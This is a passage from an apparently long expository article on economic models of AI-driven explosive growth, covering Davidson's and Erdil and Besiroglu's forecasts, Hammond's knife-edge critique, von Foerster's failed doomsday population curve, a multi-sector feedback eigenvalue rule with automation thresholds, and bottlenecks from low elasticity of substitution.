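The linearity critique also influenced Davidson's forecast by leading him to conclude that the steady growth of the last 150 years might be a passing phase. He gave only about a 25 percent chance that income per person would keep growing at around 2 percent a year until 2100. The critique alone gives no reason to expect growth to speed up rather than slow down. Without advanced AI, Davidson mostly expected growth to slow as population growth declined. He put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI this century at more than 30 percent, and the chance that it would then cause explosive growth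 at more than a third, which makes the overall chance of AI-driven explosive growth more than 10 percent.

Erdil and Besiroglu were more confident two years later. They considered explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI replaced people in most or all jobs, and they focused on testing objections such as regulation and physical limits. Trammell and Korinek gave no probabilities. They were less sure about the effect of automating research alone than about the effect of automating production, partly because in some models the reward for innovation, rather than the supply of researchers, limits growth. If each invention quickly made the last one obsolete, inventors would have too little time to recover their costs, so cheaper research might not speed up growth.

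More recent models, such as the 2026 one by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, keep the basic reasoning but let several kinds of research speed one another up. Ord questions the assumption in the equations that better technology adds to research immediately. If each cycle of research improving technology and technology improving research takes at least some fixed minimum time, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it cannot reach infinity in finite time.

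## Is the explosion a trivial result of the assumptions?

Samuel Hammond, an economist, thinks the forecasts of Davidson and of Erdil and Besiroglu add little to their assumptions. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), he calls the explosion "a trivial consequence of these knife-edge dynamics" and compares the reasoning to the old joke about an economist on a desert island who opens a tin of food by assuming a can opener. If AI systems can do every job, labour drops out of the production function and output depends only on things that investors can buy more of. Extra output then pays for more machines and AI workers, which produce more output.

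Hammond expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but he struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30 percent a year. He doubts that the returns to research measured so far will hold far outside the range of the data. He also doubts that increasing returns in one industry add up to increasing returns for the whole economy.

### An exact value against a cause

Hammond's phrase conflates two conditions. In the AK model, steady growth requires capital's exponent, α, to be exactly 1. An explosion requires only that α + r be above 1. The possible combinations can be drawn as a square, with α running from 0 to 1 along the bottom and r from 0 to 1 up the side. With a constant population, the combinations that give steady growth lie on a diagonal line, which has no area, while those that give an explosion fill the triangle above it, which is half the square.

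With α at 0.4 and r at 0.32, today's economy is in the lower triangle, where growth does not explode. Each task that machines take over raises α and moves the economy to the right, until it crosses the line at 0.68. Solow raised an exponent by 0.05 only to show how much a small change could alter the result. In the AI models, the exponent rises because machines take over tasks, and economists can check whether this is happening.

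The replication argument suggests that α equals 1 under full automation, but Erdil and Besiroglu answer the objection by pointing out that their conclusion does not need this exact value. They also say that the prediction holds across many types of model, with increasing or constant returns, and with or without delays in investment. This claim applies to growth of 30 percent a year but not to a singularity, because constant returns with fixed technology produce only exponential growth. All these models also assume that AI can replace people in most or all jobs.

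Davidson argues that the knife-edge objection also applies to steady growth, which requires the help researchers get from past discoveries to exactly offset the loss of the easiest discoveries. He sees no reason to expect this, since the two effects have different causes. He adds that this argument is "not a core part" of his case for explosive growth, which rests on the feedback from output to AI workers.

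The assumption that AI can do every job does not by itself imply explosive growth, although it makes the deduction short. If land and minerals keep α at 0.95 and technology stands still, growth eventually fades even though machines do all the work. Such an economy needs research to cross the boundary into explosive growth. Hammond is therefore wrong to say that Erdil and Besiroglu's account separates growth from technology, but he is right that the forecast can be no more certain than its premises.

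### Returns far outside the data

Hammond points out that ideas are getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues concluded that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. The AI models already include this effect. Research effort that doubles every 13 years grows by 5.3 percent a year, and at r = 0.32 it improves technology by 1.7 percent a year. Falling research productivity is why r is as low as 0.32, so raising it as a separate objection counts it twice.

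Hammond argues more convincingly that r itself will fall towards zero. His example is Qatar, where the supply of migrant workers is so large that one more adds very little. The comparison is poor because investors in an automated economy would add machines and buildings along with AI workers, but the doubt about r doesn't depend on it. Hammond quotes Charles Jones's remark that economists have done remarkably little to measure even the current size of the increasing returns from ideas.

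The doubt matters because writing the effect of past ideas as A^φ, with a fixed φ, implies that every doubling of technology makes further progress harder by the same factor. For the whole American economy, Bloom and colleagues estimate φ = −2.1, or β = 3.1. If λ is 1, each doubling multiplies the research needed for the next 1 percent gain by almost nine. The estimate comes from about 80 years of data. On Philippon's figures, American productivity has not quite quadrupled since 1930, so the data cover about two doublings.

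An explosion requires the same exponent to hold over a much wider range of technology levels. In a fully automated economy with α = 1, the growth rate of capital is proportional to A if people invest a constant share of output and little capital wears out. Technology must then double more than three times for that rate to rise tenfold, and infinitely many times for output to become infinite.

Davidson concedes that all the endogenous growth models he reviews assume a constant φ, or something equivalent. He considers this a mild assumption in Jones's theory, where φ could vary between, say, −3 and 1 without growth ever dying out or exploding. That defence works for an economy with human researchers but not for an AI model, in which a change in φ can move the economy back across the boundary between explosive and non-explosive growth.

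Growth can keep accelerating even if the exponents change, as long as they stay on the right side of the boundary. In the fully automated economy with α = 0.95, r must stay above 0.05. If λ is 1, β could rise from 3.1 to almost 20 before the acceleration stopped. In the loop where AI improves its own software on a fixed stock of chips, r must stay above 1, so a much smaller rise in β would stop the acceleration. Li and colleagues illustrate that loop with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. The acceleration would end if β rose by about 40%. If β rose by 0.1 with each doubling of software efficiency, that would happen after about four doublings, when software was about 15 times as efficient as at the start.

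Even if research eventually stopped improving technology altogether, growth would not have to be slow. Davidson notes that with full automation and α = 1, the economy would then grow at the rate

g = sA_max − δ

where A_max is the highest level that technology can reach, s is the share of output that people invest and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. Take s = 20 percent and δ = 5 percent. If a unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year at that ceiling, growth is 5 percent. If it produces two units, growth is 35 percent. So a fall in r to zero would rule out a singularity, but whether it ruled out growth of 30 percent would depend on where the ceiling was.

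The forecasters themselves acknowledge the gap in the evidence. Davidson writes that Jones's theory has explained a period when more output did not lead to more labour, so nobody has tested it under the conditions that would produce an explosion. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against high confidence in their own forecast, partly because it extends economic models beyond the range where data have supported them.

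### Whether increasing returns add up

Hammond illustrates the aggregation problem with a pizzeria that spends its growing revenue on better ways of making pizza. Its output may accelerate for a while, but the increasing returns remain inside that one business. Customers get tired of pizza and start buying hamburgers, and ideas for making pizza may not help with making hamburgers.

An AI system that can do any job could also cook hamburgers, so the economy would not run short of workers when tastes changed. But research might still spread over more and more products. This is how Peretto's model and similar models keep growth steady as the population rises, and Hammond cites such models as a reason to doubt explosive growth.

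In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Philip Trammell asks what automation would do if these models were right. He first finds that almost all of them have the odd implication that an economy could reach infinite output in an arbitrarily short time by shrinking its range of products fast enough. This follows because halving the number of products, with the same number of researchers, would double the number of people improving each one and speed up growth, and because the models assume that people will accept large enough quantities of the remaining goods in place of the lost ones.

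*The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) finds that, under standard assumptions, a permanent return to the variety of goods available in early modern times would be worth about as much as a hundredfold rise in the level of consumption. It is hard to believe that every country has overlooked such a gain.

Trammell sees two ways to make sense of these models, with opposite implications for AI. The first is that extra researchers may hardly speed up the improvement of any one product, as in Alwyn Young's 1998 model. Perhaps no team, however large, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. In the extreme case, efficiency can never improve faster than some fixed rate, even with unlimited automated research. Full automation would still let robots build more robots, and the growth rate of the robot stock would rise exponentially. Output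 would then grow faster than any exponential but would never become infinite.

Such growth might take a long time to become dramatic. Suppose the automated economy starts out growing at 5 percent a year, and its growth rate rises in proportion to efficiency. If efficiency improves by at most 2 percent a year, the growth rate doubles every 35 years at the fastest and takes at least about 90 years to reach 30 percent. If efficiency can improve by 10 percent a year, growth can reach 30 percent after 18 years.

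The alternative, which Trammell finds much less plausible, is that growth has been enormously wasteful all along. Each firm needs its own patent or trade secret to make a profit, so firms keep reinventing similar things. Automated researchers that could coordinate on a narrow range of products might then produce hyperbolic growth even if they could not build anything and were no smarter or more numerous than human researchers were generations ago.

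Hammond's aggregation argument therefore does not remove the acceleration. In one version of the models, the acceleration is slower and the singularity disappears, while in the other, acceleration is easier to achieve. The 2026 paper also describes the severely diminishing returns in the first version as empirically questionable. It concludes that the spread of research over more products is probably not the main reason growing populations have failed to speed up growth. That leaves more room for Jones's explanation, and models built on it explode when machines replace people in both production and research.

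### The population forecast that failed

A fitted curve can pass a long test and still rest on a mechanism that has stopped working. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, produced the clearest example with their forecast that the human population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, gives their equation as

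dN/dt = aN^(1+k)

where N is the number of people. They fitted it to 24 estimates of world population between the year 0 and 1958, and the best value of k was about 1, so a population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate.

In *News just in*, Hart (2026) explains the reasoning by comparing people with bacteria. Bacteria with unlimited food and warmth double at a constant pace. People can also think, so a larger population has more ingenuity to overcome the limits on its growth. Kremer modelled this feedback loop.

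With k = 1, the doubling time at any date is about half the time left before the singularity. On the curve, population was doubling roughly every 30 years in 1960. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026.*, reports that it should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

The growth rate peaked in the 1960s, soon after the forecast appeared, but total population stayed close to the forecast curve for another three decades. Stuart Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms notes that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. Alan MacEachern, a historian whom Gibbs interviewed, says the forecast stopped being accurate around 1993.

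Population had been ahead of the forecast, so slower growth took decades to bring it back to the curve. On the curve, the growth rate is 1 divided by the number of years left before the explosion, so it had to rise from 1.5 percent in 1960 to 3 percent in 1993. By then, the actual rate had been below its peak for about a quarter of a century. Anyone who checked only total population would have thought the equation was working long after its mechanism had failed.

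The mechanism failed because prosperity stopped leading to more births. The global birth rate is now about half what it was in 1960.

Von Foerster seems to have expected this kind of failure. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, recalls discussing the work with him and says that von Foerster never believed in the date. He thought that social, biological or ecological limits would act as a "people-stat", a thermostat for population. Rocha says he wanted to show that past data are a poor guide to systems that regulate themselves, and to persuade people to limit population growth before nature did.

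David Roodman's more recent hyperbola, fitted to 12,000 years of estimates of world output, has the same problem. It reaches infinity in 2047. Davidson reports that Roodman's model put growth in 2020 at 7 percent, about twice the actual rate of recent decades. When Davidson adjusted the model to start from recent growth, the median date for growth of 30 percent a year moved from 2043 to 2082, with an 80 percent range of 2035 to 2870. He attributes the error to the fall in birth rates.

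AI workers would not depend on anyone's decision to have children. But people would still decide how much output to spend on chips and power stations, and governments would decide what AI systems may do. Most of the models represent these decisions by a constant investment share, s, much as von Foerster and colleagues represented family life by a constant exponent. Trammell and Korinek find that private savers' incentives need not reduce saving enough to stop the acceleration, but this result does not cover political decisions. Erdil and Besiroglu take regulation seriously as an obstacle, although they doubt that governments could coordinate well enough and for long enough to hold growth down.

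### Telling a derived result from an assumed one

A result is derived from a mechanism rather than assumed if it still holds when the parts of the model that lack evidence are changed. The population forecast would have failed this test in 1960. Birth rates in the richer countries had been in long-term decline since about 1880 while incomes rose, so there was no good evidence that births respond to prosperity in a fixed way. Letting births fall as income rose would have removed the singularity from the model.

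The test has to exclude changes that nobody has a reason to make, or every result would fail it. Davidson gives the example of a thermostat following dY/dt = k − Y, where Y is the temperature of a room and k is now the temperature on the dial. From any starting point, the room settles at k. By Growiec's theorem, even this equation has a knife-edge, because a suitable extra term would ruin that result. But no known feature of thermostats justifies adding the term. A ceiling on technology is a fairer change to a growth model, since physical limits must apply eventually.

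With such a ceiling, output in the fully automated economy no longer becomes infinite at a finite date, so that result comes from assuming there is no ceiling. Fast growth depends much less on that assumption. Suppose that technology stops improving when capital is growing by 35 percent a year, net of 5 percent depreciation, and that scarce land and minerals keep α at 0.95. Growth then slows as capital accumulates, but capital must increase about 300-fold before its growth rate falls to 25 percent.

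## How much automation crosses the boundary when research sectors feed one another?

The software loop and the capital loop overlap in practice, though economists often model them separately. An AI system that writes better software can also help design chips, and better chips let companies run more copies of the system. In their 2026 model, Davidson and colleagues let several research sectors improve one another's tools while a growing economy pays for more research. By their figures, growth becomes explosive once AI automates 13 percent of workers' tasks in every sector. Erdil and Besiroglu's condition is far more demanding, requiring machines to do all research and almost half of workers' tasks in production.

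### Two sectors that speed each other up

Start with two sectors and a fixed number of people in each. S is the efficiency of software, and H is the computing power that a given sum of money buys. Each sector has diminishing returns of its own, but progress in one also helps research in the other:

dS/dt = aH^σ S^(1−β_S)

dH/dt = bS^τ H^(1−β_H)

The exponents σ and τ measure these spillovers. If hardware stopped improving, the first equation would reduce to the original single-sector equation with an exponent below 1, so software growth would slow toward zero. Hardware growth would likewise slow toward zero if software stopped improving.

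Now let both improve. If software becomes 1 percent better, hardware eventually becomes τ/β_H percent better, and each percent of that makes software another σ/β_S percent better. The gain grows on each trip round the loop if

στ > β_S β_H

For growth to explode, the product of the spillovers must exceed the product of the diminishing returns. For example, suppose the diminishing returns are β_S = 1 in software and β_H = 0.2 in hardware, and both spillovers are 0.5. A 1 percent improvement in software then improves hardware by 2.5 percent, which improves software by a further 1.25 percent, and growth explodes. If one of the spillovers, τ, is 0.3 instead, the further improvement in software is only 0.75 percent and growth fades. The knife-edge is at τ = 0.4, where the further improvement is exactly 1 percent.

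In this example, returns diminish five times as fast in software as in hardware. A sector where ideas quickly become harder to find can therefore take part in explosive growth if it is linked to one where this happens more slowly.

### The eigenvalue rule

With more than two sectors there are many loops, and some pass through others. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, restate the general rule that Davidson and colleagues derived. They collect the effects in a feedback matrix, M. Each entry gives the percentage by which one sector's yearly gain rises when the level reached in some sector rises by 1 percent. For the exploding example the matrix is:

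| | Software 1% better | Hardware 1% better |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain in software | 0% | +0.5% |
| Yearly gain in hardware | +0.5% | +0.8% |

If hardware improves by 1 percent and software by 0.48 percent, the yearly gain in hardware rises by 0.8 + 0.24 = 1.04 percent, and the yearly gain in software rises by 0.5 percent. In each sector, the gain rises 1.04 times as much as the level. This common factor is an eigenvalue of the matrix. Since the gains rise faster than the levels, growth rates increase in both sectors.

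A matrix can have several eigenvalues, but the largest one, ρ(M), dominates in the long run. If the population and other outside inputs stay constant, there are three cases:

- If ρ(M) is below 1, growth fades.
- If ρ(M) equals 1, growth can continue at a constant rate.
- If ρ(M) is above 1, growth speeds up and, with constant exponents, ends in a singularity.

With one sector, the matrix is the single number φ, and the rule reduces to the one for dX/dt = aX^φ. With two sectors, the largest eigenvalue exceeds 1 exactly when στ exceeds β_S β_H. "Largest" means the highest value, not the largest absolute value, because general research has an entry of about −2.1 for its effect on itself, and a negative number of that size slows growth.

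Adding a link through which one sector helps another never lowers the largest eigenvalue and may raise it. A model that leaves out such links can therefore make an explosion look harder to reach than it is, provided its other assumptions are right.

### From loops to shares of tasks

To apply the rule, Davidson and colleagues need to know how strongly AI affects each sector. The four sectors are research on software (S), research on hardware (H), general research that raises productivity across the economy (A), and the production of goods and services (Y). In each, AI takes over a share f of the tasks that workers used to do. The functions are Cobb–Douglas, so f is also AI's exponent within the labour input. If AI does 20 percent of the tasks in hardware research, 1 percent more AI labour has the same effect as 0.2 percent more researchers.

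The supply of AI labour is the product of software efficiency, computing power per dollar and the money invested in computing. One can find the condition for an explosion by raising this supply by 1 percent and adding up the percentage increases that result in the three factors.

Software research receives f_S percent more input, so software eventually becomes r_S f_S percent better, where r_S is the returns to software research. Likewise, hardware becomes r_H f_H percent better. Both improvements directly increase the supply of AI labour.

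The other two sectors increase it by making the economy richer. General technology improves by r_A f_A percent. Because people invest part of the extra output, and capital has an exponent of 0.4, output eventually rises by r_A f_A/0.6 percent. AI also produces goods itself. Workers' tasks have a combined exponent of 0.6 in production, so 1 percent more AI labour at first adds 0.6f_Y percent to output. Reinvestment divides this by 0.6 as well, which leaves f_Y. If spending on computing keeps pace with output, growth explodes when

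r_S f_S + r_H f_H + (r_A/0.6)f_A + f_Y > 1

With Davidson and colleagues' estimates this becomes

f_S + 5f_H + 0.53f_A + f_Y > 1

Erdil and Besiroglu's boundary is the special case without software and hardware, in which machines do all general research (f_A = 1). Growth then explodes if f_Y exceeds 0.47. Automating that share of workers' tasks raises capital's exponent from 0.4 to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.47 = 0.68, the same boundary as before. The new threshold is much lower because AI labour also improves the software and chips that supply it.

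### Where the four weights come from

The weight on goods is 1 because capital and labour together have constant returns, which the replication argument supports. This weight does not depend on an estimate of research.

The weight of 5 on hardware comes from work by Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two co-authors on Moore's law, the long-running rise in the number of transistors on a chip. That number grew by about 35 percent a year while research productivity, measured as percentage growth per unit of research, fell by 7 percent a year. Dividing 7 by 35 gives β = 0.2, and if λ is 1, r is 1/0.2 = 5. The estimate of r hardly depends on λ. With λ = 0.75, research productivity falls by only 5.1 percent a year, so β is about 0.15 and r is still about 5.

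Hardware has the mildest diminishing returns of the cases that Bloom and colleagues studied, even though research productivity fell faster there than in the economy as a whole. This is because research on chips grew unusually fast and chips improved enormously in return. The whole economy's productivity grew by only about 1.5 percent a year while its research productivity fell by about 5 percent. That gives a β of more than 3 for general research, or an r of about 0.32. Dividing r by 0.6 gives the weight of 0.53.

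For software, Davidson and colleagues take r to be about 1. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimate r at 0.825 for Stockfish, an open-source chess program, based on its improvement between 2013 and 2024. Cunningham and colleagues reach a rougher estimate of 1 for language models by assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research input both roughly triple each year, which makes the ratio of their growth rates 1. These figures are uncertain enough that software could fall on either side of the boundary.

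### The thresholds

The share of tasks that AI must take over is 1 divided by the sum of the weights of the sectors it enters:

| Where AI takes over tasks | Sum of weights | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| All four sectors equally | 7.53 | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 6 | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 5 | 20% |
| All sectors except hardware research | 2.53 | 40% |
| Software research only | 1 | 100% |
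| General research only | 0.53 | Not possible |

Hardware accounts for two thirds of the total weight. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, puts the effect of automating a task in hardware research at about ten times that of automating one in the production of goods, but their calibration implies five times. The factor is close to ten only if one compares hardware with general research.

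Full automation of software research alone falls exactly on the knife-edge only because r is rounded to 1. With the chess estimate of 0.825, software would fall short by 0.175, and automating 2.7 percent of tasks in each of the other three sectors would make up the difference. So whether r for software is slightly above or below 1 matters much less in the network than in a model of software alone.

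Automation below the threshold also raises growth. At 8 percent automation in every sector, the left-hand side of the condition is 0.6. If a company buys chips that add 1 percent to the supply of AI labour, the feedback loops add another 0.6 percent, then 0.36 percent, and so on, for a total of 2.5 percent. The total is about 10 percent at 12 percent automation and nearly 50 percent at 13 percent, so the effect of automation on growth rises steeply near the boundary. Davidson and colleagues calculate that 8 percent automation would be enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate.

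AI labour can grow explosively without output doing the same. If AI took over 17 percent of tasks in software and hardware research but none elsewhere, the supply of AI labour would explode, but nobody could use it to produce other goods. With Cobb–Douglas functions, automating even 1 percent of workers' tasks in production would make output infinite too. But AI labour's exponent in production would be only 0.006, so a millionfold increase in AI labour would raise output by 9 percent before any reinvestment. Cunningham and colleagues consider something like this plausible in practice, since AI may become much better at optimizing algorithms without making the same progress at work that is harder to check.

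### How soon the singularity arrives

The condition does not give a date. For that, Davidson and colleagues simulate the model with starting growth rates based on recent trends in AI:

| Tasks that AI takes over | Left-hand side of the condition | Years to the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 15% in every sector | 1.13 | about 16 |
| 20% in every sector | 1.51 | about 9 |
| All of software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | about 6 |

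The third case has a weaker overall feedback than the second but reaches the singularity sooner. Software efficiency starts out growing very fast. The computation needed to train a language model to a given standard has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012, so efficiency has roughly tripled each year. When AI does all the research on software and λ and β are both 1, the equation for software becomes

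dS/dt = νCS

where C is the amount of computing power. Software efficiency therefore keeps growing at its initial rate if C is constant, and any increase in computing power speeds it up. When AI does only 20 percent of the research, a tenfold improvement in software would cut software's growth rate by 84 percent, if computing power and the number of human researchers stayed the same. The slower loops then have to make up for this loss.

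Davidson and colleagues note that the singularity may be many decades away when automation is just above the threshold. Slower initial growth also delays it. If wear and tear is ignored, halving every initial growth rate doubles the time to the singularity, from 16 years to 32 and from six years to 12.

The starting rates are a weak point because they require unrealistic rates of investment. The total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, but it started from a small base, and AI companies used money that investors could have put elsewhere. A whole economy has no such outside source of funds. If its capital is worth three times its yearly output, increasing that capital by 50 percent a year would require investing 150 percent of output. Davidson and colleagues therefore also run a version with slower initial growth, which delays the singularity. The six-year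 figure is better read as an illustration of how fast growth can accelerate in the model than as a forecast.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that Y in the economic loop can initially stand for one AI company's revenue instead of GDP. The company spends its earnings from better models on more chips and data. This loop can speed up progress while AI is still a small part of the economy, but as AI spending grows relative to output, economy-wide limits on investment also apply to the loop.

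### Land and other fixed factors

Davidson and colleagues find that a fixed factor with a 10 percent share, such as land, has only a small effect on their result. Suppose land has an exponent of 0.1 in the formula for goods production, which reduces capital's exponent from 0.4 to 0.3. Reinvestment then adds less to output, so the weight on goods falls from 1 to 0.86 and the weight on general research from 0.53 to 0.46. The threshold for equal automation in every sector rises only from 13.3 to 13.7 percent, because most of the feedback comes from hardware research, which this change does not affect.

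A fixed factor would matter more if research also depended on one. If each kind of research had a fixed factor with an exponent of 0.1, the threshold would be about 15 percent. Full automation of software research alone would no longer reach the knife-edge, because its weight would fall to 0.9, but a little automation of hardware research would make up the difference.

As in the fully automated economy with α = 0.95, the small effect depends on the Cobb–Douglas form, which keeps land's share of income constant. If machines were a poor substitute for land, land's share would grow as other inputs became abundant, and we could infer little about its later importance from an initial share of 10 percent.

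### What the low threshold depends on

The eigenvalue rule follows deductively from the equations and is much more secure than the 13 percent figure. Under the rule, a sector that cannot explode alone may do so as part of a network, which is a reason to study the links between sectors. The rule also replaces an argument about one exponent with a condition that many combinations of automation can satisfy.

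The estimate for hardware research affects that figure more than any other numerical estimate does. It has better support than the estimate for general research in that it draws on more doublings. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times between 1971 and 2014, the period Bloom and colleagues studied, while American productivity has doubled only about twice since 1930. But the model extends the same exponent to infinitely many further doublings. It also applies an estimate based on the number of transistors to computing power per dollar, which also depends on the cost of making chips. If the returns to hardware research fell from 5 to 1, the threshold for equal automation would rise from 13 to 28 percent.

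Hardware is also the slowest part of the technological loop. A better design adds no computing power until someone has built the chips, and Ord stresses the practical limits on how quickly a new generation of chips can follow the last. The model leaves out this delay.

Cunningham and colleagues drop the assumption of constant exponents. They apply the eigenvalue rule to the strength of each link at a given moment, which shows whether growth is accelerating now but not whether it will keep accelerating. If some links weaken, the result may be only a "growth spurt". In their example, AI may very quickly improve code that uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity, but the code's efficiency can only double before it reaches the limit. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands or more and may have much further to go, so the length of a spurt depends on which algorithms AI is helping to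 improve.

Davidson and colleagues' simulations also assume that automation happens in a single jump. For example, AI takes over 15 percent of tasks on the first day and never takes over any more. The immediate jump makes the singularity come too soon, because companies need time to adopt AI. Keeping automation fixed afterward makes the singularity come too late, or prevents it, if better AI can do more tasks. In Tadepalli's model, progress in AI increases the share of research tasks that AI can perform. An economy with 10 percent automation, which is below the threshold in Davidson and colleagues' model, might then cross that threshold through its own progress in AI.

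The current value of f therefore matters. Davidson and colleagues describe the share of automated tasks as observable, but Tadepalli points out that researchers have no agreed way to measure how much of AI research is automated. Counting tasks is difficult because the model weights all tasks equally. If AI does 13 of the 100 steps in designing a chip, but those steps account for only 3 percent of what researchers contribute, the relevant f is 0.03.

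The threshold is low mainly because of the choice of ε = 1. With Cobb–Douglas functions, an unlimited supply of AI labour can compensate for a fixed amount of human labour, even if people still do 87 percent of the tasks. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out bottlenecks, which they believe are important in practice. They show that explosive growth remains possible with bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

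## Does the explosion survive when some tasks are bottlenecks?

In a Cobb–Douglas economy, enough machines can make up for a shortage of anything else, because the elasticity of substitution, ε, is exactly 1. This value is a boundary. If ε is slightly higher or lower, the long run changes in kind. To see how, give machines, K, and labour, L, equal weight in a more general function:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (ε − 1)/ε

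As ε approaches 1, ρ approaches 0 and the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function √(KL). Suppose the economy has one worker, and the number of machines rises from 100 to 10,000:

| ε | Output with 100 machines | Output with 10,000 machines | Effect of 1% more machines by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | +0.0001% |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | +0.5% |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | +0.99% |

At ε = 0.5, output never exceeds 2, however many machines the worker has.

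The last column gives capital's exponent at that point, α, which determines how strongly output feeds back into investment. Suppose people invest a fixed share s of output, technology is constant and machines never wear out. At ε = 0.5, the economy ends up adding the same number of machines every year. At ε = 1, the stock of machines grows like the square of time. At ε = 2, output approaches a quarter of K, so capital grows exponentially at a rate that approaches s/4, even though nobody has automated the worker's job.

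If technology multiplies all output and machines do all the research, growth explodes when α + r exceeds 1, as before. But α now changes as machines accumulate, unless ε = 1. When ε is below 1, α falls towards 0, so growth explodes only if r exceeds 1. When ε is above 1, α rises towards 1, so almost any positive r is enough.

How much this matters depends on how far ε is from 1. When ε is below 1, output in this example cannot exceed 2^(ε/(1−ε)), which is 2 at ε = 0.5, 512 at ε = 0.9 and about 6 × 10^29 at ε = 0.99. A Cobb–Douglas function is therefore a good approximation for a long time if the true value of ε is 0.99, but a bad one almost at once if it is 0.5.

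### What is essential and hard to improve

Aghion and colleagues base their case for bottlenecks on William Baumol's 1967 observation that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slow ones, including many services, take up more of spending. Growth then depends less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In a passage reproduced in The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, they add that the same problem can prevent explosive growth when AI automates research.

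The reason lies in the equation for ideas. Suppose that some research tasks always need people, that ε between research tasks is below 1 and that the number of human researchers is fixed. Even an unlimited supply of AI labour then leaves

dA/dt = a constant × A^φ

which is the equation for human research with a larger constant. AI can raise the growth rate at first, but with φ below 1 growth fades again.

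Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks weak links. They calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share c of the economy's costs, output rises by a factor of

[1/(1 − c)]^(ε/(1−ε))

Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP. For cognitive work, they suppose that the tasks make up a third.

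| ε | Infinitely productive software | Infinitely productive cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 times | 1.19 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.75 | 1.06 times | 3.4 times |
| 0.9 | 1.2 times | 38 times |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

These estimates are too low beyond the short run because they assume displaced workers stay idle. If all the resources freed by automation could move to the remaining tasks, the power would be 1/(1 − ε) instead of ε/(1 − ε). At ε = 0.3, the gain from automating cognitive work would then be 78 percent instead of 19 percent.

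Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value for ε, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They cite a review of many studies that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3, and newer studies that put it at 0.4 to 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower than these estimates, which partly reflect firms moving tasks from workers to machines. Computers provide separate evidence. The share of business income paid to owners of computers fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent recently, although computing power grew enormously. If ε were above 1, cheaper computing should have raised that share. Jones makes the same point less formally in an essay discussed in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), noting that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s,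 but its user is not 100 million times more productive.

This evidence supports an ε below 1 fairly well. But a low ε matters only while some tasks still need people, and we can't tell from the estimates how long that will last.

### Infinite intelligence in a laboratory

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the same reasoning to research. In his model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines to maximize the speed of progress. Machines currently account for about a third of research spending. If they became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, and ε were 0.5, progress would speed up by a factor of (2/3)^(−2), or 2.25. Many of those machines are microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings, which AI cannot replace. If AI did only half of the machine tasks, the factor would be 1.44.

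Automating tasks that people now do has a much larger effect. If machines were infinitely productive, automating a quarter of the human tasks would make progress 4 times as fast, and automating 90 percent would make it 225 times as fast. Even then, a tenfold acceleration would require AI to take over about half of the human tasks.

The value of 0.5 comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, who estimated how the contributions of team members combine in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They found that ε was below 1 in every field and about 0.5 in the median field. But they compared teams of people, so the result may not carry over to people working with AI. Jones also expects the value to matter less in pure mathematics or software design, where almost all the tasks are cognitive and AI could automate nearly everything, than in drug development, which depends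 on experiments.

These factors describe an immediate jump in research pace per dollar spent. Whether growth then keeps accelerating depends on feedback that the model leaves out, such as larger budgets.

### Seventy years of automation

To find out how weak links have affected growth so far, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far each was automated in each decade. By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, so the share left to people shrank by about 1.7 percent a year.

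They combine this count with official statistics and infer that machines improved at their tasks by at least 3.6 percentage points a year more than people did at theirs. Better machines alone would not have sustained growth, because spending on the automated tasks would have dwindled. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87 percent of its later growth in total factor productivity.

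The count of tasks is the weak point, because if the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between machines and people drops from 3.6 points to 0.1. The estimated gap also fell between versions of the paper. It was at least 5 points across the industries studied in the abstract that Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) reproduced in February, and at least 3 by late March.

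In their simulations of the future, Jones and Tonetti let part of output fund research, with r at one third. New ideas improve machines faster than they improve people, and firms automate a task once a machine does it more cheaply. In one version, machines keep improving at the pace of the whole business sector. In the other, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, where machine improvement outpaces that of people by 9.5 percentage points a year.

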